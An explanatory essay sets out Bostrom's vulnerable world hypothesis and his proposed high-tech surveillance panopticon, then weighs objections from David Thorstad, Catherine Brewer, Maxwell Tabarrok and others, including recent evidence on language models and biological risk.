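# Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, Its Surveillance Remedy, and David Thorstad's Objections

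## What Bostrom argues and what he proposes

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the claim that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing, global governance, or both become far stronger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and worked out its consequences in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), while he was at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. One consequence is that states might need to watch all their citizens all the time.

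### The urn and the easy nuclear bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since humanity has never had a careful policy about which technologies it develops. He adds that we can't put a ball back, because we can't un-invent a technology.

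Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, are enough. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government banned nuclear physics, the expelled physicists would guess at the reason until some of them worked it out, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. Confiscating the ingredients would come too late, because glass is already everywhere.

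Cities would then start to disappear. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, subject to informant networks, police raids and on-the-spot execution for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb, and the next society that learns to make sheet glass could rediscover the method. The story shows that a black ball is conceivable but not how likely one is, and Bostrom gives no probability.

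### The hypothesis and its terms

In its precise form, the VWH holds that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point attain capabilities that make civilizational devastation "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is the present world order, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack the real-time surveillance and interception they would need to make illegal acts by individuals or small groups virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
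- Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. People and states act from the whole human range of motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

The anarchy therefore exists partly among individuals, as well as among states. For example, governments everywhere try to prevent murder, but murders still happen.

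Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. For comparison, he notes that 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because his concern is whether the default outcome is bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks that even people who are highly suspicious of surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. A separate version of the hypothesis, the x-VWH, covers extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

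### Four kinds of vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Easily made nuclear weapons are the standard example. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the case might not qualify. A pathogen that took the same team a year to make would qualify if a single release could kill billions.

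The argument depends heavily on the size of the residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. They need not cooperate, since a few hundred who each destroyed one city would be enough. The rate is his judgement, not a measurement, but some real groups have had something like the motive. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

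In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, even if none of them are fanatics. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had weapons, notably on submarines, that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If submarines had instead been easy to track, one nuclear explosion could have destroyed other warheads over a wider radius, and launches had been very hard to detect, whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unharmed. Each side might then have attacked out of fear that the other was about to.

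In Type-2b, many actors each do a little of the damage. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. Ordinary driving and electricity use would then be enough to wreck civilization.

In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and its discovery leads by default to devastation that nobody intended. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Existing analysis puts the chance of this at practically nil, but it could be wrong. For example, before the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, scientists calculated that a new thermonuclear bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly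 assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom reserves Type-0 for bad luck, where even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead. If rivals accept a known risk because they fear each other, he classifies the case as Type-2a.

### Ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

The VWH describes what happens by default, so a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed. Bostrom lists four ways to change the default: restrict technological development, alter the distribution of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance.

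Bostrom quickly dismisses a general halt to technology. It would require nearly all inventive activity to stop everywhere, and he would regard the resulting stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He prefers the principle of "differential technological development", under which researchers and funders slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. For instance, they might avoid developing laser methods that would make uranium easier to enrich, and work on monitoring disease outbreaks. This buys time, but it is not a lasting solution where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances.

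Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many willing destroyers a given black ball would require, so he spreads the probability roughly evenly over orders of magnitude. On this assumption, a technology that enables one person to kill a million people is about as likely as one that enables them to kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. That range spans about four powers of ten. Halving the residual moves it by only 0.3 of a power of ten (the base-10 logarithm of 2), which is about 8 per cent of the range.

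The prospects for Type-2b are also poor. Suppose an action saves each person who takes it a fraction of their annual income, but civilization collapses if half of humanity takes it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. Even if people became altruistic enough to raise the threshold from 1 to 2 per cent, this would avert disaster only where the saving fell between the two. Type-2a is more hopeful, because a change of attitude in a few powerful states could make a large difference.

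Narrower measures have gaps too. Secrecy fails when others rediscover the secret, controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available, and deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. That leaves preventive policing for Type-1, by which Bostrom means the capacity to stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from carrying out a highly illegal act. Punishing someone who has already released a pathogen comes too late to prevent the harm, so the state has to detect the preparations and interrupt them.

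Policing does not solve Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which states themselves are the danger. A government with perfect control over its citizens can still launch a first strike. Bostrom thinks stronger social control may have worsened wars, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. He argues that effective global governance would make the solution trivial, because it could forbid every state to use the technology destructively and inspect them all. It could also make each state cut its emissions in the "worse global warming" case. Mass surveillance would add little there, since emissions build up slowly and governments can hold polluters to account later.

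Some dangers call for both remedies. If one malicious release could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its population would endanger everybody else, and Bostrom would treat it as a delinquent even if it declined because its constitution protects privacy. In *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a shorter restatement for the magazine Aeon, Bostrom and van der Merwe ask for a world order with one decision-making entity, a "singleton". This need not be a world government, since a dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation could also fill the role.

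Type-0 vulnerabilities fit this scheme least well, because better coordination would not prevent the catastrophe if well-coordinated actors would still have run the fatal experiment. Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities".

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what really intensive preventive policing could look like, Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon". It works as follows:

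1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The Orwellian name is deliberate.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. Software interprets the feed in real time and classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects.
3. If the software detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
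4. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
5. A wearer who carries on after repeated warnings may face arrest or another penalty.

People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles. To protect privacy, software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human overseers watch the officers for abuse. In a variant, the system sends an anonymized feed to 100 random citizens and passes it on to the authorities if at least ten of them think it deserves a closer look.

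Bostrom writes that if the price of monitoring one person for a year falls to around US$140, the whole world could be under continuous watch for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to almost US$1.1 trillion a year, which was slightly above 1 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates and below it after adjustment for price differences between countries. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many forms of crime, provided that it "works as advertised". He does not cost the cameras, data centres or staff separately, so the US$140 is best read as a target price.

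Bostrom argues against waiting until a black ball appears, because a surveillance system would take many years to build, while the warning might last days or hours. For example, a laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it for mass destruction. He also points to the Cold War, when decades of fear produced only limited disarmament. He raises the possibility of building the surveillance capacity in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" carries a risk even if nobody activates it.

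### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the VWH is true, and adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Two years later, Bostrom and van der Merwe took the same position.

Bostrom also names dangers in his own remedies. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, allow an intolerant majority to impose its views on everyone, and make people blandly conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no rival system left to show that something better was possible. He also lists benefits, such as less crime and fewer wars, but says little about how to weigh them against the dangers and doesn't judge which are greater. He argues for a narrow capacity to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns and to resolve disputes that could end in devastation.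 As first steps, he suggests modest measures in biotechnology, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

Bostrom concludes that the Vulnerable World Hypothesis provides a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that other reasons can outweigh. He writes that the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional to the probability" of the hypothesis. Whether this amounts to a recommendation is disputed.

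The argument therefore depends on how probable the danger is and on the downsides of preventing it. David Thorstad writes about both questions on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He is an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt University who received his doctorate from Harvard in 2020 and then worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, according to his university page, *David Thorstad*. In *Blog update* (2023), he says he shares many premises with effective altruists, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. He is sympathetic to consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, and to maximizing expected value. But he is sceptical that humanity currently faces high levels of existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. An existential catastrophe would be much worse than the VWH's threshold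 of 15 per cent of people dying, so his doubts about existential risk do not by themselves refute Bostrom.

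## Is the evidence for high risk good enough?

In his blog series "Exaggerating the risks", Thorstad argues that estimates of existential risk are too high. Parts 9 to 17 cover biology, the topic closest to Bostrom's argument, because an engineered pandemic is the nearest real counterpart to a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom names synthetic biology as a field in which one discovery could suddenly enable individuals to kill hundreds of millions of people.

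### Thorstad's case against the biological estimates

Thorstad (2023) reports in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13: Ord on Biorisk)* that many leading effective altruists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1 and 3.3 per cent. He thinks these estimates are too high. He had trouble getting anyone to tell him exactly what the threat was, so he started with the reasons biosecurity and public health experts give for doubt, then asked whether the arguments for high risk overcome them.

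Some of the reasons concern how hard it is for disease to wipe out a species. The fossil record contains one confirmed case of disease driving a mammal extinct, a rat on Christmas Island. The great plagues killed 25 to 50 per cent of people in the regions they struck, and civilization there faltered but recovered. Today's denser and more connected societies are easier to infect, but they have modern medicine and public health. Thorstad cites an estimate that simple measures that used no drugs or vaccines may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020.

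Other reasons concern how hard it is to make a weapon. The Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height, but an expert Thorstad quotes concludes that in 20 years it never produced a biological weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. The expert admits that outsiders don't know everything about the programme, and a commenter on the post adds that the Soviets would have kept the most dangerous work the most secret. As for amateurs, Thorstad cites Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who expect a bioterrorist attack to be crude and kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios assume.

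Thorstad then considers the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which estimates the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Ord describes accidents at high-security laboratories and "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new abilities in order to study them. Thorstad accepts these facts but denies that they support the 1 in 30 estimate. A thousand-page report on gain-of-function research, which the US government commissioned in 2014, modelled no outcome worse than 80 million deaths. Ord also suggests that states might build a pathogen that threatens everyone as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that states already have a more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons, and that such a claim needs more than a sentence of support. Finally, Ord asks what will happen when so many people are able to start a pandemic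 that they include a murderous cult. Thorstad objects that asking this question does not amount to an argument that the risk is high.

Thorstad is right that nothing in the passages he examines yields a figure of 1 in 30. But showing that an estimate lacks support doesn't show that it is wrong, and Part 13 offers no alternative figure. When the hosts of the podcast Bio(un)ethical interviewed him in 2025, they recalled that he had been reluctant to give a number on another podcast, EA Critiques. He had said there that, if he had to, he would put total existential risk a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's 1 in 6, or about 1 in 600.

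One of Thorstad's arguments is weak. He says that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the relevant comparison is 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill more than half of the people they infect.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Ord's main example of people with the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that he says sought "the destruction of humanity". It had several thousand members, some with advanced skills in chemistry and biology. It killed 22 people with nerve agents. It also tried and failed to weaponize anthrax.

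Thorstad says Ord gets Aum's motive wrong. In an earlier post, he argued that Aum wanted to exterminate nonbelievers and expected its own followers to survive and rebuild Japan, then the world. He adds that a motive would not be enough, because Ord must also show that biotechnology will soon provide the means.

The correction only slightly weakens Bostrom's argument, since he says only that Aum would probably have used the weapons it sought. A sect that wanted to kill everyone outside it would be dangerous enough for the VWH even if it planned to survive. Aum's failure with anthrax is better evidence for Thorstad, because even an organized group with trained scientists could not do what it wanted in the 1990s. However, a Type-1 vulnerability is by definition a technology that removes this difficulty, so the failure is little evidence about whether one will appear later.

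### How much the experts agree

Thorstad relies heavily on expert opinion. He writes that most experts are "deeply skeptical" of Ord's claim and that Ord therefore needs especially strong arguments. Several readers of Part 13 disputed this. One checked Part 10, where Thorstad had set out much of the expert case, and counted two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four.

Another reader pointed to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which forecasters and subject experts estimated various risks and could revise their answers. For the risk from engineered pathogens, the median estimate among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, while the experts' rose from 0.7 to 1 per cent. The reader complained that Thorstad had reported only the first change. The experts' final estimate is also about a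 third of Ord's, so they were not deeply sceptical of the risk.

Thorstad replied that he thought his claim was uncontroversial. He had some support from Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who had spent 13 years on an EU member state's biological advisory board and thought that even 1 per cent was far too high, unless governments and laboratories spread dangerous agents unnecessarily. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so they may not represent their field. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* also explains that the organizers collected the forecasts on catastrophic and extinction risk from pathogens without written reasons, for fear of spreading dangerous information. As a result, nobody can check the reasoning behind the 1 per cent.

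In the Bio(un)ethical interview, Thorstad rejects such forecasts more generally. He argues that people who forecast well over a year or two have not shown they can do so over a century, and that their answers vary widely. He adds that when the true risk is tiny, a few high answers pull the average up. That is true of a mean, but the tournament figures are medians, which a few outliers barely change. On this evidence, neither side can claim an expert consensus.

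### Devastation is a lower bar than extinction

Even if Thorstad is entirely right about extinction, much of his evidence does not apply to the VWH. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or about 1.2 billion people today. The fossil record doesn't help, because a species can lose far more than 15 per cent of its members and leave no sign of it. The argument that some people would survive in remote places or on submarines doesn't help either.

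The plagues even count against Thorstad. He and Ord both treat a regional death rate of 25 to 50 per cent as evidence that civilization is resilient, and Ord thinks it would probably survive a similar rate worldwide. But a worldwide plague that deadly would far exceed Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

Nuclear war is a similar case. Thorstad observes that effective altruists examined it and found it unlikely to kill everybody, but it could still devastate civilization. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had a less than even chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. He also notes that the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was very low throughout.

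Thorstad's evidence about weapons applies better to the VWH. If the Soviet state could not make a biological weapon that was useful in battle, a small group is unlikely to kill a billion people by the same means. The government report's worst case of 80 million deaths is about 1 per cent of the world's population, far below even the lower threshold. Both points are evidence against a present Type-1 vulnerability in biology, but the VWH covers every technology that anyone may ever invent.

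### Technologies that nobody has invented

It is hard to say what evidence could count against a claim that broad. Past survival is some evidence, but weaker than it may seem. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has made 1,000 major inventions and that each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball. The chance of drawing none would be about 37 per cent, so a clean record would be unsurprising. The chance of drawing at least one in the next 1,000 would still be about 63 per cent. A clean record therefore limits how common black balls can be among inventions like past ones, but it can't show that the urn has none.

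In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) adds that the danger may be one that nobody can yet recognize. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. He had taught physics and chemistry, but the relevant physics was new. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in oxide. A strong spark with a little oxygen could burn the whole surface, but the inhabitants would never have seen fire and would think it impossible until they understood a good deal of chemistry.

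Nielsen considers the natural objection that if such a thing were easy, it would already have happened by chance. He answers that chance has produced very few of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, whereas scientists search deliberately and know where to look. He contrasts the VWH with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which such capabilities are extremely unlikely, and treats the two as ends of a range. He doesn't conclude that the world is vulnerable.

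The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks for more measurable evidence. He notes that many people in the technology industry were saying that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, but he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose index of weapon lethality rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons scored about the same per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

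This is a good objection to the claim that the world is already becoming more vulnerable in this way. It is a weaker objection to the VWH, because a black ball could arrive without a rising trend before it. Nobody could have predicted the power of the Hiroshima bomb from a chart of the most destructive bombs up to 1944. Still, a rising trend would be evidence for Bostrom's hypothesis, so its absence is slight evidence against it.

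Byrnes objects to Thorstad that even if amateur biology were certain to be very dangerous in 2085, no empirical study could show it now. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Part 13 on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that present evidence can still help. For example, researchers could check whether laboratory accidents rise as the cost of reading DNA falls, and project the trend forward. He added that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

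Thorstad argues that the burden of proof lies with those who claim high risk, because "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". When his interviewers asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said that he means "implausible", and that the disagreement comes down to priors, the probabilities people start with before they look at the evidence. Both sides often agree that the evidence is thin, so each stays close to its prior. His principle therefore can't settle the matter for someone who doesn't already share his sense of what is plausible.

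The interviewers also objected that some wild predictions come true, and that someone in 1750 who foresaw flights to the moon would have had little evidence. They compared such predictions to needles in a haystack. Thorstad replied that we should ask how likely the searcher is to recognize a needle, and how likely to mistake hay for one. Later he pointed to the record of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who once feared that self-replicating nanorobots would destroy humanity and thought that only superintelligent AI could prevent it. Yudkowsky now warns that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. This record is a reason not to bet on any particular catastrophe, but Bostrom does not claim to know which technology will be the black ball.

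Another of Thorstad's arguments fits the VWH more closely. He describes a "regression to the inscrutable", in which people examine asteroids, volcanoes and climate change, find that none is likely to end humanity, and then start worrying about dangers that nobody can study. That would be good reasoning if they already knew that the total risk was high. Otherwise, each danger they rule out should lower their estimate of the total. An unknown invention is about as inscrutable as a danger can be, and Bostrom has no independent evidence that the urn contains a black ball. His claim that nobody should be confident that it doesn't contain one is easier to defend.

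### Language models and biological misuse

Artificial intelligence has since provided a partial test of whether technology is increasing the number of people who could cause catastrophic harm. In 2024 Thorstad devoted Parts 15 and 16 to the claim that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, create biological risks. Many people doubted this claim at the time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review by researchers from several universities and companies, described the existing studies as early, often speculative and limited in method. It concluded that the language models and specialized biological tools then available posed no immediate risk.

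By April 2025 OpenAI had reversed its earlier assessment, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since November 2023, published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. People with doctorates answer fewer than half of the institute's biology questions correctly. A model first outscored them in 2024, and later models are far ahead of them.

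AISI says that knowledge alone is far from enough, so its results on practical work matter more. Non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology procedure as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI tested this in a real laboratory and found that novices could succeed at hard practical tasks.

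Other evidence suggests that the risk is lower. In a randomized trial, 5.2 per cent of participants with a language model completed an entire laboratory workflow, against 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but this difference was not statistically significant either, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked: Why are Attacks So Rare?*, Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. The interviews reassured her that biological weapons are hard to make and that AI may change this less in the near term than people fear.

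The companies that build the models take the danger seriously but don't call it likely. In September 2025 Anthropic placed it among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has in effect made Bostrom's Type-1 argument, that if many people who want to kill millions get an easy way to do it, one of them eventually will. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which quotes him, notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence and that no AI-enabled biological attack has yet happened.

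*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if models gain certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A fivefold increase is large, but 100,000 deaths is about one twelve-thousandth of Bostrom's threshold.

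On balance, these findings slightly favour Bostrom. AISI's repeated tests are the closest thing so far to the data series Hanson wanted, although they measure how much models can help, not how much harm small groups have done. They also supply some of the evidence Thorstad found missing in Ord, namely that the means are spreading as well as the motive. They do not show that anyone could make a pathogen capable of killing a billion people, and they lend even less support to a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe.

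Evidence about safeguards also matters, because a technology is a black ball only if ordinary controls fail to contain it. In October 2026 AISI reported on open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data works well and leaves the models' other abilities largely intact. But the protection may not last if someone trains a model further.

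## What surveillance would cost and whether it would work

Bostrom's remedy for technologies that ordinary controls cannot contain is to watch everybody, which could itself do harm. Thorstad's separate blog series "Harms" starts from the premise that efforts to reduce existential risk have "important benefits but also identifiable harms". His December 2024 overview lists four harms: distraction from other pressing issues, surveillance, delayed technological development and inequality. Bostrom could accept the premise, since a pro tanto reason for surveillance is compatible with harms that count against it.

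Catherine Brewer also criticizes Bostrom's proposal in detail in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that she says she wrote quickly and isn't very confident in. She first assumes that good people run the surveillance system, that it is extremely effective, that everyone has agreed to it democratically and that it covers the whole world. She then drops these assumptions one at a time.

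### Costs in the best case

Brewer expects surveillance to limit free thought even if everything goes right. She relies on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that new ideas often challenge the mainstream and form best away from public view. Richards also says that surveillance "inclines us to the mainstream and the boring". Keeping the system secret would not prevent this harm for long, because the secret would probably get out. Secret surveillance would also be undemocratic and make blackmail easier.

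Surveillance might also reduce trust, though this is less certain. Bostrom suggests it could make people trust each other more, while Brewer thinks it could equally make them paranoid. She adds, more speculatively, that trusting someone is valuable partly because we don't trust everybody, so trust would be less valuable if monitoring made strangers safe by default.

Bostrom already concedes that surveillance might make people blandly conventional, but how large the effect would be is a harder question. When a reader raised the anxiety of being watched, Brewer answered that people might feel little of it if trusted authorities introduced the system gradually. She noted that British people now seem basically fine with cameras in public places. Her main worry is that some harms, such as the risk of totalitarianism and the effects on free speech and eccentricity, might appear only when surveillance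 is very extensive.

If she is right, we can learn little from Britain's street cameras about a device that records people at home. Bostrom's modest first steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories, would also look fairly harmless, because they would be far below the level of surveillance at which the worst effects begin.

### How many people are dangerous

Brewer also doubts that so many people need watching, since only those with the motive, knowledge and means to cause a catastrophe are a threat. Some groups might cause one to achieve something else, and governments could sometimes negotiate with them. Nobody can bargain with a cult that wants destruction for its own sake, but she expects such people to be fewer, less well connected and less competent.

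This is a reasonable argument about present dangers, but a Type-1 vulnerability would give the means to people who now lack them. Shrinking the apocalyptic residual would also help less than one might expect. On the assumption behind Bostrom's estimate for halving it, even a 90% cut would reduce the risk by only about a quarter.

Brewer is puzzled that terrible acts keep not happening even though they seem feasible and some people want to commit them. She offers three explanations: the acts are harder than they look, the people are less competent than we imagine, or existing prevention works better than we think. The first two weaken the case for surveillance. She later agreed that the third could strengthen it if surveillance currently stops most of these acts.

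### Rulers who misuse the system

The objections become more serious if the people in charge might be bad. A system that can stop almost any act gives its operators the power to suppress whatever they dislike, including attempts to remove them. Brewer points out that Bostrom counts permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk. Surveillance meant to prevent one catastrophe could therefore make permanent totalitarianism more likely.

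A government could come to misuse surveillance even if it began with good intentions. Once the cameras are in place, using them against ordinary crime costs little, and Bostrom lists the reduction in crime as a benefit. But countries disagree about what should be a crime. Brewer imagines a semi-authoritarian leader who uses the system to prevent peaceful protests. An international agreement could limit what states may punish, but each state would have strong incentives to break it.

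People who want to cause a catastrophe might also apply for jobs in the surveillance administration, especially if it had closed off their other options. Bostrom's design partly addresses this by having software do most of the watching and having others watch the officers. Brewer replied in 2022 that attackers could easily fool image-classification systems. AI has improved enormously since then, which makes software that interprets the video much more plausible, but this doesn't show that it could withstand deliberate deception. Better software also doesn't constrain a government that can change what the software looks for.

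In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a panopticon would be a bad idea even if existential risk were all that mattered. In his view, a state that watches everybody could stay rich and powerful without preventing pandemics, and might even create them to keep its position. He also argues that a global surveillance state could not risk being overthrown if it had to prevent disasters far into the future.

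One commenter replied that the danger might be temporary, so unusually strong surveillance could also be temporary, and limited to particular activities. That is possible, but rulers would have to give up an extraordinary power at the right moment, and the commenter did not explain why they would. Tabarrok has not shown that a surveillance state would probably cause a pandemic either. His argument is best read as a reason to count the state among the possible sources of catastrophe, since Bostrom's account of Type-1 vulnerabilities includes only individuals and small groups.

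Another response to Bostrom, meant to add to his policy framework rather than criticize it, links totalitarianism to the apocalyptic residual, the people who want to destroy everything. If oppressive rule makes more people want this, surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to stop. By Bostrom's reckoning, however, doubling the residual would raise the risk only slightly, though a tenfold increase would matter more. Either increase would give the police more attempts to intercept.

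### Whether Bostrom recommends it

Tabarrok says Bostrom holds that even a small credence in the VWH requires states to control and watch everyone continuously. Several readers objected that Bostrom doesn't claim this. Bostrom says surveillance would be necessary if a single malicious use of a biological technology could kill billions of people, a claim about one kind of black ball.

Tabarrok admitted that his wording had been a little sloppy, but Bostrom's text gave him some support. Bostrom writes, among the policy implications at the start of his paper, that a general capacity to deal with such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Here he states what governments would need for protection, but leaves open whether the protection is worth having. A reader who defended Bostrom on this point still thought he should have been clearer, given how many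 people had got the wrong impression.

Tabarrok suggested that even if the deadly pathogen exists, very good vaccines, protective equipment or genetic improvements to the immune system would work instead of surveillance. A commenter replied that if any of these were enough, the pathogen would by definition not be a black ball. Tabarrok answered that the claim that surveillance is necessary would then be trivial, because it would be true by definition.

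He is right about the definition, and this limits what Bostrom can infer from any real pathogen. A government would have to know that no defence could work in time before concluding that everyone must wear a camera. But inventing a defence is not enough, because a vaccine must reach most of the world, while the pathogen has to be released only once. Tabarrok thinks the outcome depends on relative costs. If infecting someone costs five dollars, a vaccine at one dollar a dose might be a sufficient defence.

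### How reliable it would have to be

Surveillance must also work well enough to justify its harms, and Brewer leaves open whether this is technically feasible. To see how demanding this standard is, suppose that each of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's estimated residual makes one attempt and the system stops 99.9 per cent of them. Eight attempts would succeed. If each destroyed a city of five million, 40 million people would die, which would be dreadful but is about half of one per cent of humanity and far below Bostrom's threshold.

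If each attempt could release a pathogen that kills billions, eight successes would be far too many. To keep the chance of even one success below 1 per cent, the system could miss only about one attempt in 800,000. Surveillance would therefore work best against weapons with limited effects, and would be most likely to fail in the case that Bostrom uses to justify it most strongly.

The workload from false alarms would be manageable. If the software wrongly flagged each person once a year, it would produce about 22 million false alarms a day worldwide. At five minutes each, about 230,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could deal with them. But officers would check on everyone about once a year for something innocent, and Brewer expects such mistakes to discourage unusual ideas and behaviour. Making the software more sensitive, so that it misses fewer attackers, would produce more false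 alarms.

Brewer also fears that a surveillance system that appeared to work would make governments less willing to pay for other defences, leaving them unprepared when it failed. Bostrom does not ask anyone to abandon those defences, and Brewer accepts that surveillance could be one layer among several.

Brewer's argument about consent is less convincing. She calls global surveillance a collective action problem, in which each person gives up a great deal and gains relatively little, and concludes that people would probably not agree to it democratically. This explains why hardly anyone would volunteer to be the only person wearing a camera. But a vote binds everybody, so voters can compare a world where everyone is watched with one where nobody is. The result would depend largely on how afraid people were. Brewer is more convincing when she says that consent matters more here than for most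 policies, because whoever misuses the system can use it against democracy itself.

### Global governance

Thorstad's list of harms does not cover global governance, and neither do the two topics he hoped to add to the series, regulatory capture and opportunity cost. The objections to global governance come from other sources. They need separate treatment because Bostrom proposes it for a different purpose than surveillance, mainly to restrain states.

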